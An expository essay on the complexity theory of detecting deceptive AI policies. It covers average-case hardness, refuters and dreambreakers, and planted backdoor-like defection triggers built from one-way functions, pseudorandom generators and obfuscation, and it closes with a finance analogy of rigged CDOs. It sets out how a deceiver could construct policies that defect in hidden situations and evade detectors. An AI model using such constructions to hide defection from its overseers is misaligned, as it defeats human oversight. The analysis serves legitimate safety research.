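For inspections, much of that advantage comes from deterrence. Suppose a violator gains d if the inspector misses the violation and loses b if the inspector detects it, while honest behaviour brings 0. Avenhaus shows that honesty is the better choice if the probability of a miss is below b/(b + d). In the game with families A and B, the miss rate is 1/3, so honesty is better as long as the penalty b is more than half the gain d. An imperfect detector can therefore remove the motive in the reply's first premise.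 No penalty deters a deceiver that can use family C, because the detector never catches deception in that family.

False alarms make deterrence harder. If inspections sometimes accuse honest parties, and everyone is behaving honestly, the inspector would prefer not to inspect. But once inspections stop, parties can gain from violations again. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to commit credibly to inspecting every time and to announce a false-alarm rate. A higher rate lowers the chance of missing a violation, and the inspector sets it just high enough to make honesty the best choice.

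### Repeated play

Repetition can favour either player, depending on what happens after a failed attempt. If the developer draws a detector afresh each time and one catch ends the game, a deceiver that needs to succeed five times in a row has a chance of (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%. If failed attempts carry no penalty and one success is enough, its chance over five attempts is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%.

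The deceiver can also learn about the detector from each attempt. Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, notes that most data-mining algorithms assume the process generating the data is independent of the person analysing it. In spam and fraud detection, adversaries instead change their data to avoid detection, and a detector's performance can fall rapidly after deployment. Developers can update the detector in response, but they can't learn from deceptions that nobody notices.

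The deceiver can exploit updating even if the developer eventually learns the truth about every instance. Suppose the developer always runs the detector that would have caught more of the past deceptions, and runs D1 when the two are tied. The deceiver repeats the sequence B, A, A. D1 runs first and misses the B instance, which D2 would have caught. D2 now has the better record, so it runs on the two A instances and catches one of them on average. D1 would have caught both, so the records are tied again and the cycle restarts. The developer catches only 1/3 of deceptions, half the rate that random choice guarantees.

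This updating rule is a version of the learning rule in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, which proves that the deceiver's problem is NP-hard even in zero-sum games. But the theorem is about the worst case, and in a game as small as this one a person can find a damaging sequence by hand. Developers who rely on the theorem for protection face the same objection that critics raise against the hardness of detection.

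### Honest instances

The deceiver's choice changes only the distribution of deceptive instances. Honest agents have no reason to look for instances that confuse the detector, so its false-alarm rate on typical honest cases should stay about the same. Dritsoula (2017) models attack detection with this asymmetry, in that the attacker generates only the malicious data.

Overall accuracy can therefore stay high even when a detector misses every deception. Suppose that D1 examines 10,000 instances, of which 100 are deceptive, and raises false alarms on 1% of the 9,900 honest ones. With typical deceptions, it raises 99 false alarms and catches 99 deceptions, so its accuracy is 99%. If the deceiver switches to family B, D1 raises the same 99 false alarms and misses all 100 deceptions. Its accuracy falls only to about 98%, but every instance it flags is honest.

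The critics' argument still applies to honest instances. If most honest policies are easy to verify, a sound detector can clear most of them even when deceivers pick the hardest instances they can find. Developers can use a representative sample of honest cases to estimate how many it clears, but they can't use a sample of past deceptions in the same way to estimate how often it misses deception, because the next deceiver may choose different instances.

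### What Yao's principle leaves open

Yao's principle guarantees that a worst distribution exists, but not that a deceiver can find it or generate instances from it. In *Favorite Theorems* (2006), Fortnow writes that the principle applies "when we don't consider the algorithmic complexity of the players". Computing the best strategies means solving a linear program with an unknown probability for every possible instance, and there are too many instances to list even when each is only 100 bits long.

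The deceiver doesn't need the exact optimum. Lipton and Young prove that it can come within ε of the best result by choosing uniformly at random from a list of about ln(N)/(2ε^2) instances, where N is the number of detectors that the developer could use. If those are all the acceptable detectors whose programs fit in a million bits, and ε is 0.1, about 35 million instances are enough. A computer could easily store such a list if each instance were small. But the proof only shows that a suitable list exists, and finding it may require far more computation than the deceiver can do.

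The best list can also depend on how unreliable the deceiver wants the detector to be. In *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, Ben-David and Blais (2020) write that a distribution that keeps low-complexity algorithms from being reliably correct may still let them do slightly better than guessing. They prove that, for many measures of complexity, a single distribution is hard at every level of error, but this result too shows only that such a distribution exists.

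Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, describe the same gap for NP as a whole. There is a distribution on which any NP problem that is easy on average is also easy in the worst case. But a deceiver would need a samplable distribution, one that an efficient randomized program can generate. Nobody has proved that if P ≠ NP, some NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution. Detection could therefore be hard in the worst case even if no deceiver with realistic computing power could produce the hard instances.

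## Whether a deceiver can find hard instances

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, uses a story to distinguish the existence of hard instances from the ability to find them. Professor Grouse asked his class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss did it almost at once. In Impagliazzo's version, Grouse becomes obsessed with humiliating Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. Grouse has to show the class an answer afterwards, so he can use only problems with short, easily checked solutions, which are the problems in NP. In deception detection, Grouse corresponds to the deceiver and Gauss to the detector.

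### What Grouse can do in five worlds

Grouse's chances depend on unresolved questions about computation. Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds, which differ in how hard NP problems are and for whom.

In Algorithmica, either P equals NP or something with much the same practical consequences is true. Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding one, so Grouse cannot stump him. A detector could efficiently find a defection in any policy circuit that had one, so choosing the circuit would not help the deceiver.

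In Impagliazzo's Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution. Hard instances exist, but finding them is intractable. Impagliazzo imagines that Gauss's teacher, Grouse, might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that he can't solve in a month. In this world, a deceiver with limited computing power would gain little from the existence of hard instances.

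In Pessiland, some problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist. Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Similarly, a deceiver in Pessiland could produce policies that no efficient detector can classify, but it wouldn't know whether or when those policies defect.

In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so Grouse can stump Gauss by picking an answer first and building the problem from it. Cryptomania also has public-key cryptography, which lets two people agree on a secret while others listen. There, Grouse and a favourite pupil can settle on a problem and its answer by talking openly in class, and Gauss still can't solve it.

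Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world because RSA encryption seemed secure, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". The usual assumptions of cryptography imply that a deceiver can produce hard instances. The hardness theorems rest on a weaker assumption, that P differs from NP. What follows from this is less clear, because it excludes Algorithmica but not Heuristica.

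### The price of a hard instance in Heuristica

Impagliazzo writes that real life is presumably "not so adversarial that it would solve intractable problems" just to make trouble for us, so for practical purposes Heuristica would be indistinguishable from Algorithmica. Critics and defenders of the hardness theorems disagree about whether this remark applies to deception. Chip designers don't want the solver to fail, but whoever produces a deceptive policy may want the detector to fail. Even so, a deceiver in Heuristica would have to do the computation needed to find a hard instance.

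The usual definition of "easy on average", due to Leonid Levin, limits the deceiver's advantage by requiring hard instances to become rarer as they become harder. Leaving aside the effect of instance size, at most about 1 instance in T^ε may take the solver more than T steps, for some fixed ε above 0. Finding such an instance by random sampling therefore takes about T^ε attempts or more. If ε is 1/2, an instance that takes the solver more than a million steps takes about a thousand attempts or more to find. The deceiver may still do less work than the solver, since a thousand quick attempts could take less computation than a million steps, but its advantage is at most polynomial.

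Levin's definition also requires the solver never to answer wrongly, though it may run out of time. A detector built on such a solver could be sound, in which case it would label the hard instances a deceiver found "unresolved" rather than "honest".

Impagliazzo then questions his own remark. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem can grow with the time spent thinking it up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, so that one that took time T to think up takes 2T to solve. If its solution suggests a second problem, 3T has gone into thinking up that one, and solving it takes 6T. Both times triple at each step, so the eleventh problem takes about 59,000 times as long to solve as the first. By the same reasoning, a policy produced by a very long training run could take a lot of computation to check even in Heuristica, because so much computation went into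 producing it.

Impagliazzo's other example is circuit design. An engineer who wants the smallest circuit for some task needs a way to check that a candidate does the task correctly. In Heuristica the check works on most circuits, but the engineer cares only about the smallest ones, and it may fail on those. Strong optimisation could therefore lead to hard instances even when nobody is trying to defeat the check, which is a reason to doubt that the critics' argument holds whenever no deceiver selects the policy.

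### Using a solver to find its own errors

A developer in Heuristica has to know where the instances come from, because each distribution may need a different algorithm. Critics would be better off in a world where one algorithm does well on every distribution. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy...*, call this world Super-Heuristica. SAT would still be hard in the worst case there, but a developer could build a single detector without needing to know who supplies the instances, as long as the supplier was efficient.

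Gutfreund and colleagues prove that Super-Heuristica doesn't exist. Their theorem has two parts:

1. If P differs from NP, then for every deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that tries to decide SAT, there is a samplable distribution on which it errs with probability at least 1/6, for infinitely many formula lengths.
2. If no efficient randomised algorithm solves SAT, then for every randomised polynomial-time algorithm that tries to, there is a samplable distribution on which it errs with probability above 3/100, again for infinitely many lengths.

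The proof uses a solver to find the solver's own errors. The solver is deterministic and answers only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". To search for a satisfying assignment, the procedure first runs the solver on the whole formula. If the answer is "satisfiable", it runs the solver again with the first variable set to true and then with it set to false. It keeps a version that the solver calls satisfiable and repeats this with the next variable until every variable has a value. It then checks whether the resulting assignment makes the formula true, so it never reports an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula.

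The search may also run into a contradiction. The three-fact agent's rule is (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3). A faulty solver might call this rule satisfiable, but call it unsatisfiable both when x1 is true and when x1 is false. At least one of these three answers must be wrong, because x1 is either true or false. The search then stops and outputs the three formulas.

The statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which the search finds no satisfying assignment" is in NP. If it is true, such a formula and an assignment that satisfies it are evidence that one can check efficiently, by verifying the assignment and running the search to confirm that it fails. Because SAT is NP-complete, one can efficiently write the statement as a formula Φn that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. This argument doesn't work for the simpler statement "the solver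 errs on some formula of length n", because the error might be calling an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, and no known kind of short evidence would always reveal that.

If P differs from NP, the search must fail at infinitely many lengths, and at each of them Φn is satisfiable. Running the search on Φn itself then leads to one of three outcomes:

- The solver calls Φn unsatisfiable. This is an error, so the procedure outputs Φn.
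- The search runs into a contradiction and outputs the formulas involved, of which there are at most three.
- The search finds a satisfying assignment for Φn. This assignment contains a satisfiable formula x of length n on which the search is known to fail. The procedure runs the search on x. Either the solver calls x unsatisfiable, which is an error, or the search runs into a contradiction and again outputs at most three formulas.

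The procedure always ends with at most three formulas, at least one of which the solver gets wrong. The formulas may have length n or the greater length of Φn. To produce formulas of one chosen length, the sampler combines two runs, which gives up to six candidates, and picks one at random, hence the 1/6. For a randomised solver, the proof fixes the solver's coin flips and shows that, for most ways of fixing them, the errors the procedure finds are also errors of the randomised solver.

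The second part of the theorem also covers a developer who picks a detector at random for each instance, as in the game with D1 and D2, because a random choice among efficient detectors is an efficient randomised detector. If detection is NP-hard in the way that SAT is, randomising can't remove every error that an efficient sampler could exploit.

### The order of quantifiers

The theorem does not exclude Heuristica. Gutfreund and colleagues show that every efficient algorithm has a samplable distribution on which it often errs, but this distribution can depend on the algorithm. To exclude Heuristica, one would have to show that a single samplable distribution, fixed before the algorithm is chosen, is hard for every efficient algorithm.

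In the theorem, the developer commits to a detector and the deceiver then builds a generator of instances against it. If the developer replaces the detector, the deceiver can build a new generator. A single distribution that was hard for every efficient detector would let the deceiver commit first and even publish its generator, because no efficient detector would do well, even if its designer had studied that generator. Cryptography needs this stronger kind of hardness because a code has to withstand attacks invented after its release.

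Von Neumann's minimax theorem makes the order of moves irrelevant when the players can randomise freely, which suggests that a single distribution could be hard for every efficient solver. Gutfreund and colleagues construct one in a similar way. Their sampler picks a random program from a list that slowly lengthens as n grows, runs it, and outputs the result. For any given efficient solver, the list eventually includes a program that generates hard instances for it, so this one distribution causes errors in every efficient algorithm. However, the sampler needs slightly more than polynomial time, because it must be able to run every polynomial-time program, and the guaranteed error rate falls towards zero as the list gets longer.

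### Policies with a known defection

An error by the solver isn't necessarily useful to a deceiver. Suppose someone converts the three formulas into policy circuits, each of which defects exactly when its formula is true. The solver may err by calling an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, which would be a false alarm about an honest policy. Even if one of the three policies is deceptive and the detector clears it, the deceiver doesn't know which one it is or when it defects.

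Gutfreund and colleagues mention a tool that would solve this problem, which the computer scientist Adam Smith suggested to them. They call it a "dreambreaker" because it would disprove anyone's claim to have an efficient and correct SAT solver. It would output a satisfiable formula that the solver rejects, together with an assignment that satisfies it. *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) showed how to build one. If P differs from NP, the procedure takes the program of any efficient search algorithm for SAT and efficiently produces such a formula and assignment for infinitely many lengths.

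In terms of policy circuits, the procedure outputs a policy and a situation in which that policy defects. A detector that clears a policy whenever its search finds no defection will clear this one. The deceiver knows exactly when the policy will defect, and anyone who learns the situation can confirm the defection by running the circuit once.

We can use a solver to help find solutions to formulas that it can't solve by running it on a longer formula, Φn, that describes its failures on shorter ones. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment for Φn, that assignment contains both a formula that the solver rejects and a solution to it. The case where the solver rejects Φn is harder. The rejection is correct if Φn is unsatisfiable, but if Φn is satisfiable, the solver has made an error and nobody has a solution to Φn yet.

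Bogdanov and colleagues deal with this by making Φn cover a range of lengths, so that it encodes the statement "the solver rejects some satisfiable formula whose length is between n^(1/k) and n", for a suitable constant k. Suppose that from some length onwards the solver never finds a satisfying assignment for any Φn. It then wrongly rejects the first satisfiable one, which makes a longer Φ satisfiable. The solver rejects that one too, and so on without end.

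The solutions are nested, because a solution to each Φ in the chain consists mainly of an earlier Φ and a solution to it. The innermost formula's size doesn't grow with n, so exhaustive search can solve it. The procedure then works outwards to build solutions to the other formulas, without needing the solver to succeed on any of them.

The method also works against randomised search algorithms. If no efficient randomised algorithm solves SAT, the method outputs a formula and a satisfying assignment with probability approaching 1, and the search algorithm rejects the formula more than two-thirds of the time.

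A sound detector avoids this error because it doesn't treat a failed search as evidence of honesty. It would have to return "unresolved" for the same policy. The dreambreaker's deceptive policy then helps the deceiver only if someone deploys unresolved policies.

### How often the deceiver succeeds

Worst-case hardness guarantees only that a solver fails at infinitely many input lengths, and the gaps between those lengths could be enormous. A deceiver that needs a policy of a particular size might therefore find that the detector makes no errors near that size.

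Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* (2011) shows that a plausible assumption stronger than P ≠ NP removes this restriction. The assumption is that, for some constant c and every n above 1, every efficient randomised solver fails on some formula whose length is between n and n^c. Under this assumption, there is a sampler that produces errors at every n.

Vereshchagin also raises the error rate for randomised solvers from 3/100 to just under 1/3, if the sampler may vary the length of its formulas. For formulas of one exact length, his rate is just under 1/24. The improvement comes from choosing more carefully among the three formulas. The sampler runs the solver many times on each. If the solver gives its more frequent answer less than two-thirds of the time on some formula, the sampler outputs that formula, because the solver then errs on it at least about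 a third of the time, whichever answer is correct. Otherwise the sampler picks one of the three at random, with lower probability for those on which the solver is more consistent.

These low rates apply to solvers that give only a yes or no answer. For solvers that must find a satisfying assignment, Vereshchagin's version of the same construction produces a satisfiable formula that the solver fails to solve with probability arbitrarily close to 1, again at infinitely many lengths. Gutfreund and colleagues note that the rate of 1/6 also understates what is possible against a deterministic yes-or-no solver. Because there are at most six candidates, one of six fixed procedures must output a formula that the solver gets wrong with certainty at infinitely many lengths, though the theorem doesn't identify which one.

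### What the deceiver must know and compute

The procedure of Gutfreund and colleagues needs the solver's program, because the formula Φn describes the solver's computation. A deceiver that can only submit instances and see the answers can't write this formula. But Gutfreund and colleagues report that Albert Atserias later found a version that only needs to query the solver, if the solver is a small circuit. For some detectors, then, a deceiver can make many queries instead of reading the program. This weakens the second premise of the defenders' reply, which requires the deceiver to know enough about the detector to predict where it fails.

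The deceiver also needs more computing power than the detector, and this may be the most serious limitation. Suppose the solver takes n^a steps on formulas of length n. A formula that describes n^a steps of computation must have length roughly n^a or more, and running the solver on a formula of length n^a takes (n^a)^a steps, or n^(a²). Gutfreund and colleagues give the running time of their procedure as n^(d·a²), where d is an unspecified constant.

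Even if d were only 1, the cost would soon get out of hand. At a billion steps per second and n = 1,000, the times would be as follows:

| Solver's running time | Time for the solver | Time for the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| n^2 | 0.001 seconds | about 17 minutes |
| n^3 | 1 second | about 32 billion years |

Theorists regard both procedures as efficient because their running time is polynomial for any fixed a. A deceiver with a realistic computing budget could not run the second, and might not be able to run the first.

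The same problem arises with the solvers people use in practice. A SAT solver that runs for 5,000 seconds on one core, the limit in the 2025 SAT Competition, performs trillions of steps. A formula that recorded each step would have trillions of symbols, far more than the solver could read in that time. A practical deceiver would do better to start from formulas already known to be hard, such as random ones near the satisfiability threshold. The theorem's value is that it derives hard instances from worst-case hardness alone.

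Gutfreund and colleagues consider the difference in computing power fundamental. The sampler in their theorem can simulate the algorithm it defeats, and they doubt that their methods could produce a single distribution that is hard for algorithms with more time than the sampler. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI agent can fool a developer who has much more computing power. It applies better when the detector can use only a little computing power on each output, for example because it checks millions a day, while the deceiver can spend months on one.

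Bogdanov and colleagues defend giving the problem-setter more time than the solver. They find it reasonable to suppose that Grouse would spend longer devising a problem than Gauss would spend trying to solve it. Grouse can humiliate Gauss without working faster than him, as long as Gauss can check the answer when he sees it.

They also construct, for any polynomial time limit t(n), a single sampler that defeats every search algorithm running within that limit, so the deceiver needs to know the detector's time limit but not its program. The sampler runs in polynomial time but takes longer than t(n). It treats the first i programs in a standard list as one combined solver, which runs each program for t(n) steps and accepts the first correct assignment. A formula that defeats the combined solver therefore defeats all i programs.

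At length n the sampler considers only the first n programs, so a detector is guaranteed to be affected only once n reaches its place in the list. A million-bit program would be at roughly place 2^1,000,000. The sampler shows that a deceiver does not, in principle, need to know the detector, but it does not help a deceiver fool a particular detector with a policy of realistic size.

### Detection problems other than SAT

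A refuter is a procedure that finds a given algorithm's errors. *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (Chen, Jin, Santhanam and Williams, 2022) extends the result of Gutfreund and colleagues to many other classes of problems. One is PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, such as deciding who can force a win in many games. If PSPACE differs from P, then for a broad range of the hardest problems in PSPACE, every polynomial-time algorithm has an efficient refuter.

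Such a refuter can find errors that it apparently can't verify. A satisfying assignment proves that a solver was wrong to reject a formula, but most theorists doubt that PSPACE problems have short proofs of this kind. Chen and colleagues find the result very counterintuitive. A deceiver that used such a refuter could generate instances on which the detector errs, but might be unable to confirm any particular error.

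The results depend on the problem being complete for its class, as SAT is for NP. Chen and colleagues show that, under plausible conjectures, NP also contains problems that have no polynomial-time algorithm and no efficient refuters. Every polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem makes errors, but for at least some of these algorithms, no efficient procedure can find the errors. Showing that a detection problem is hard therefore doesn't show that a deceiver can find the detector's errors. The results do apply to the question of whether a policy circuit ever defects, because that question is equivalent to SAT.

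### The search for a single hard distribution

As far as anyone knows, NP could be exponentially hard in the worst case and still easy on average (Ilango and Lombardi, 2025, *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity*). A deceiver would then be in an extreme form of Heuristica.

The most direct kind of proof that would rule out Heuristica probably can't work. Such a proof would show how to solve any SAT instance by running a solver that does well on average on a list of questions fixed in advance, without looking at the solver's program. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed in 2003 that no such method exists for an NP-complete problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which theorists consider unlikely. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP with questions such as "is there a plan that works against every response?", and a collapse would mean that, beyond some point, adding more layers of "there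 is" and "for every" doesn't make the questions harder. Gutfreund and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using the solver's program, but the distribution they get depends on the solver.

Progress has been greater for the hierarchy as a whole. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem that Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021. If every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average under every samplable distribution, then every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that takes at most about 2^(n/log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For n = 1,000 and a factor of 1, this is about 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,000 for a search through all strings of n bits. It follows that if some problem in the hierarchy exceeds this bound in the worst case, then some problem in it is hard on average under one samplable distribution.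 A deceiver could then commit to its generator first. But the hard problem might lie above NP, so the theorem doesn't settle whether an NP question like "does this circuit ever defect?" is hard on average.

Goldberg and colleagues study two tasks involving short programs that may consult a solver for problems in the hierarchy. The first is to distinguish strings that such a program can output within t steps from strings that none can output even if the time limit rises to some power of t. They prove that this task is easy exactly when the whole hierarchy is easy on average. The second task raises the limit only from t to t plus a polynomial in the length of the string, and it is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Showing that worst-case hardness in the hierarchy always yields average-case hardness therefore requires showing that an efficient algorithm for the first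 task always yields one for the second.

Goldberg and colleagues also prove that any argument for this step must use techniques that don't "relativize". An argument relativizes if it still works when every program can query the same extra source of answers, called an oracle. They show that, with a suitable oracle, the first task is easy while the finer version stays hard. The method of Gutfreund and colleagues relativizes, even though it uses the solver's code, so it isn't enough to prove this step.

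Ilango and Lombardi obtain a single hard distribution by assuming sub-exponentially secure indistinguishability obfuscation, which is a strong cryptographic assumption. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that no efficient algorithm can determine which of two equally large programs with identical behaviour was the original. Sub-exponential security means that this holds even against attackers with much more than polynomial time. Under this assumption, if finding a satisfying assignment for a circuit takes nearly as long as exhaustive search in the worst case, then it also takes nearly as long for circuits drawn from some samplable distribution.

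A deceiver can make a hard instance by picking one situation at random, writing a policy that defects only there, and obfuscating it. To see why finding the defection is hard, suppose a circuit C is true for exactly one assignment. Flipping a random set of inputs before they reach C gives a circuit that is also true for exactly one assignment, but that assignment is completely random. The flipped circuit therefore behaves just like a policy that defects in one random situation, and after obfuscation no efficient test can tell the two apart. A detector that could find the defection in the random policies could also find it in the flipped circuit, and undoing the flips would give the satisfying assignment of C. An older result by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani extends the argument to circuits with more than one satisfying assignment.

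This result depends heavily on the obfuscation assumption. Komargodski and colleagues showed in 2014 that indistinguishability obfuscation and worst-case hardness together imply one-way functions, which Grouse needs to win. Ilango and Lombardi point out that the known ways to build such obfuscation rest on assumptions that already make NP hard on average, so using it merely to exclude Heuristica seems circular. They also prove that the average case can be about as hard as the worst case. A deceiver with this kind of obfuscation wouldn't need to know anything about the detector, and could make the policy in much less time than the detector would need to find the defection.

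## Hard instances whose answer the deceiver knows

If one-way functions exist, a deceiver can make a hard instance without obfuscation or studying the detector. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert on nearly all its outputs. Given y = f(x) for a randomly chosen x, an algorithm inverts f if it finds x or any other input that f maps to y. As x gets longer, every efficient algorithm's chance of success shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of the length of x.

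A planted instance is a hard instance built together with its hidden answer. To make one, the deceiver picks an input x, computes y = f(x), and poses the problem of finding an input that gives y. The deceiver already knows one answer, x.

The procedures of Gutfreund and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues derive hard instances from worst-case hardness alone, but they need more computing power than the detector they defeat. With a one-way function, the deceiver only has to evaluate the function once, so it can have far less computing power than the detector. It also only needs to know roughly how much computation the detector can do.

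### Multiplying and factoring

Multiplying two large primes is the most familiar candidate for a one-way function. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, use 7019 and 5683 as a small example. Multiplying them by hand takes a minute or two and gives 39,888,977. Someone who starts from the product and tries primes in order has to test about 750 before reaching 5683.

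The gap between the time needed to multiply two primes and the time needed to factor their product widens quickly with size. In February 2020, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues announced a record factorisation of RSA-250, a challenge number with 250 decimal digits (829 bits). The computation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two 125-digit factors in well under a millisecond.

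They used the number field sieve, the fastest known general method, which takes roughly this many steps for a number N:

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 617-digit number, the size used in common 2,048-bit RSA keys, takes about 200 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-250. Multiplying its two factors by the schoolbook method takes only about six times as many steps as multiplying those of RSA-250.

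A deceiver could build a policy around such a number, N. Suppose an agent reads two whole numbers greater than 1 and defects only if their product is N. Anyone can read the agent's program, but they would have to factor N to find an input that makes it defect. The deceiver already knows such an input because it chose the factors.

This policy hides which inputs make the agent defect, but a detector can still tell that some do. Fast tests can show that N isn't prime without finding its factors, and if N isn't prime, some pair of inputs triggers the defection. The detector could therefore quickly label the policy "deceptive". To avoid this label, the deceiver needs a deceptive instance that looks like an honest one.

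One-way functions also let a deceiver build hard instances whose answer it knows. Johan Håstad and colleagues proved in 1999 that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose an agent stores a 200-bit string y and defects only if a generator G, which turns 100 bits into 200, maps its input to y. If the deceiver made y by running G on a secret seed, the agent defects on that seed. If y is truly random, the agent almost certainly never defects, because at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings are outputs of G.

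An efficient detector must clear these deceptive policies about as often as it clears the honest ones, or it would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. No feasible detector therefore catches these policies, as with family C in the earlier game. Some honest programs have a similar form. For example, software that checks a password often compares a scrambled version of the input with a stored string.

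### A SAT solver against Goldreich's function

Critics of the hardness theorems point to SAT solvers, so it matters how solvers do on planted instances. In 2000, the cryptographer Oded Goldreich proposed a simple one-way function that maps n input bits to n output bits, computing each output bit from a few input bits by the same fixed rule. Cook, Etesami and colleagues (2013), in *On the One-Way Function Candidate Proposed by Goldreich*, tested a version in which each output bit depends on five randomly chosen input bits. The rule adds the first three bits to the product of the last two and outputs 1 if the total is odd. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the total is 1 + 0 + 1 + (1 × 1) = 3, so the output is 1.

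Inverting the function is a SAT problem. Each output bit rules out 16 of the 32 possible values of its five inputs, and each excluded value adds one clause to the formula. A 100-bit input therefore gives 100 variables and 1,600 clauses, which is tiny compared with industrial SAT problems.

Cook and colleagues ran the solver MiniSat on such formulas, using a 2 GHz laptop and a new random wiring for each trial. The running time appeared to grow exponentially with n. On their plot, the size axis extends only to 180 bits, and the time axis runs from a thousandth of a second to 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In an earlier version of the paper, they judged the attack infeasible for inputs of a few hundred bits, although people had used MiniSat on other formulas with several thousand variables.

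Newer solvers would probably get further, but if the running time really grows exponentially, extra speed helps little. Adding enough bits to double the running time ten times cancels out a thousandfold speed-up.

A more serious doubt is that the function may be hard to invert only for SAT solvers. If the rule only checked whether the sum of three bits is odd, many backtracking solvers would still take exponential time, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, would invert the function quickly. The tested rule contains a product of two bits, so Gaussian elimination cannot be applied directly. One can still guess enough bits to know a factor of every product, then solve the remaining linear equations. Cook and colleagues note that this is faster than plain backtracking but still takes exponential time.

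They also prove that two restricted kinds of backtracking search take exponential time on nearly all inputs, for suitable rules with enough bits per output. A "drunk" search may pick the next variable cleverly but chooses at random which value to try first. A "myopic" search sees only some of the output bits when making its early choices. Both searches soon make a wrong guess that looks consistent with everything nearby. This leaves an unsatisfiable problem that they can refute only by a very long search.

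Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because an unrestricted search could guess every bit correctly on its first try. The theorems also leave out clause learning, which MiniSat uses, so the experiment and the proofs cover different algorithms. No one has proved that Goldreich's function is one-way. Andrej Bogdanov and Youming Qiao found an efficient way to invert some variants with many more output bits than input bits, so a deceiver using such a function has to choose its parameters carefully.

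### Bad assets hidden in financial derivatives

In finance, the deceiver can be a bank selling derivatives for profit. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on other assets, such as mortgages. Arora and colleagues first describe a contrived derivative that contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. The seller knows the factors and can estimate the contract's value, but no buyer can.

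Nobody sells such a contract, but their main result concerns products closer to the ones banks do sell, collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pay investors from a pool of mortgages or other debts. In the model, a bank sells many CDOs at once. The mortgages belong to classes, such as loans in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. In a few classes, the "lemons", every mortgage defaults, while mortgages in the other classes default with probability one half. Only the bank knows which classes are lemons, but everyone can see which mortgages are in which pool.

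The bank gains by concentrating the lemons. Suppose a pool has 10,000 mortgages, all from different classes, and its CDO pays a fixed sum unless more than 5,150 of them default. Without lemons, about 5,000 default, with a standard deviation of 50, so the CDO fails to pay about 0.1% of the time. If 600 of the mortgages (6%) are lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 5,300, and the CDO pays only about 0.1% of the time.

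Suppose the bank sells 6,000 such CDOs and has 60,000 lemon mortgages to place. If it spreads them evenly, each pool gets 10 and about 11 CDOs fail. If it packs them into 100 pools, about 108 fail. Buyers who paid the price of an honest portfolio bear the extra losses. In practice the bank also has to hide the pattern, which limits how many pools it can rig.

A rigged portfolio contains a cluster, a set of CDOs that draw unusually often on the same set of asset classes. In a graph that links each CDO to the classes in its pool, the cluster is a dense subgraph. Random pooling almost never produces one, so a buyer with unlimited computing power could look for clusters without knowing which classes are lemons. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives an example with 1,000 CDOs and 1,000 asset classes. If 20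 of those classes were lemons, a buyer who tried every possible set of 20 would have to check about 3 × 10^41 sets.

Arora and colleagues compare two ways to generate a portfolio of CDOs. In an honest portfolio, each CDO is linked to D classes at random. In a rigged one, the bank secretly picks a cluster of CDOs and classes, then replaces roughly √D of each chosen CDO's random links with extra links to the chosen classes. They rely on the planted dense subgraph assumption, which holds that no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of portfolio apart, provided that the cluster isn't too large. Rigging a portfolio takes the bank little more computation than drawing up an honest one.

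The buyers' loss depends on the product. Let there be N asset classes and M CDOs, each with D mortgages, and let n be the expected number of lemon classes. The loss is the fall in expected payout when the number of lemon classes goes from zero to 2n, the most the model allows. The formulas below hold for large markets and leave out constant factors and logarithms. The figures in brackets are for N/M = 4 and D = 400.

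| Product | Loss with random pools | Loss with a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No derivatives | n | n |
| CDO that pays all or nothing | n × N/(M√D) (0.2n) | n × √(N/M) (2n) |
| CDO whose payout falls gradually | n × N/(MD) (0.01n) | n × √(N/(MD)) (0.1n) |

Buyers who can detect clusters refuse rigged portfolios and bear only the loss in the middle column. Buyers who can't detect them risk the loss in the right column, which is ten times as large in this example for both types of CDO. With the all-or-nothing CDO, they end up worse off than without derivatives. With the more common CDO, whose payout falls gradually, they are still better off, though by less than economists had thought. The worst case is an all-or-nothing CDO built from other CDOs, where the loss rises from almost nothing to N/4, compared with an expected payout of N/2 from all the mortgages if none are lemons.

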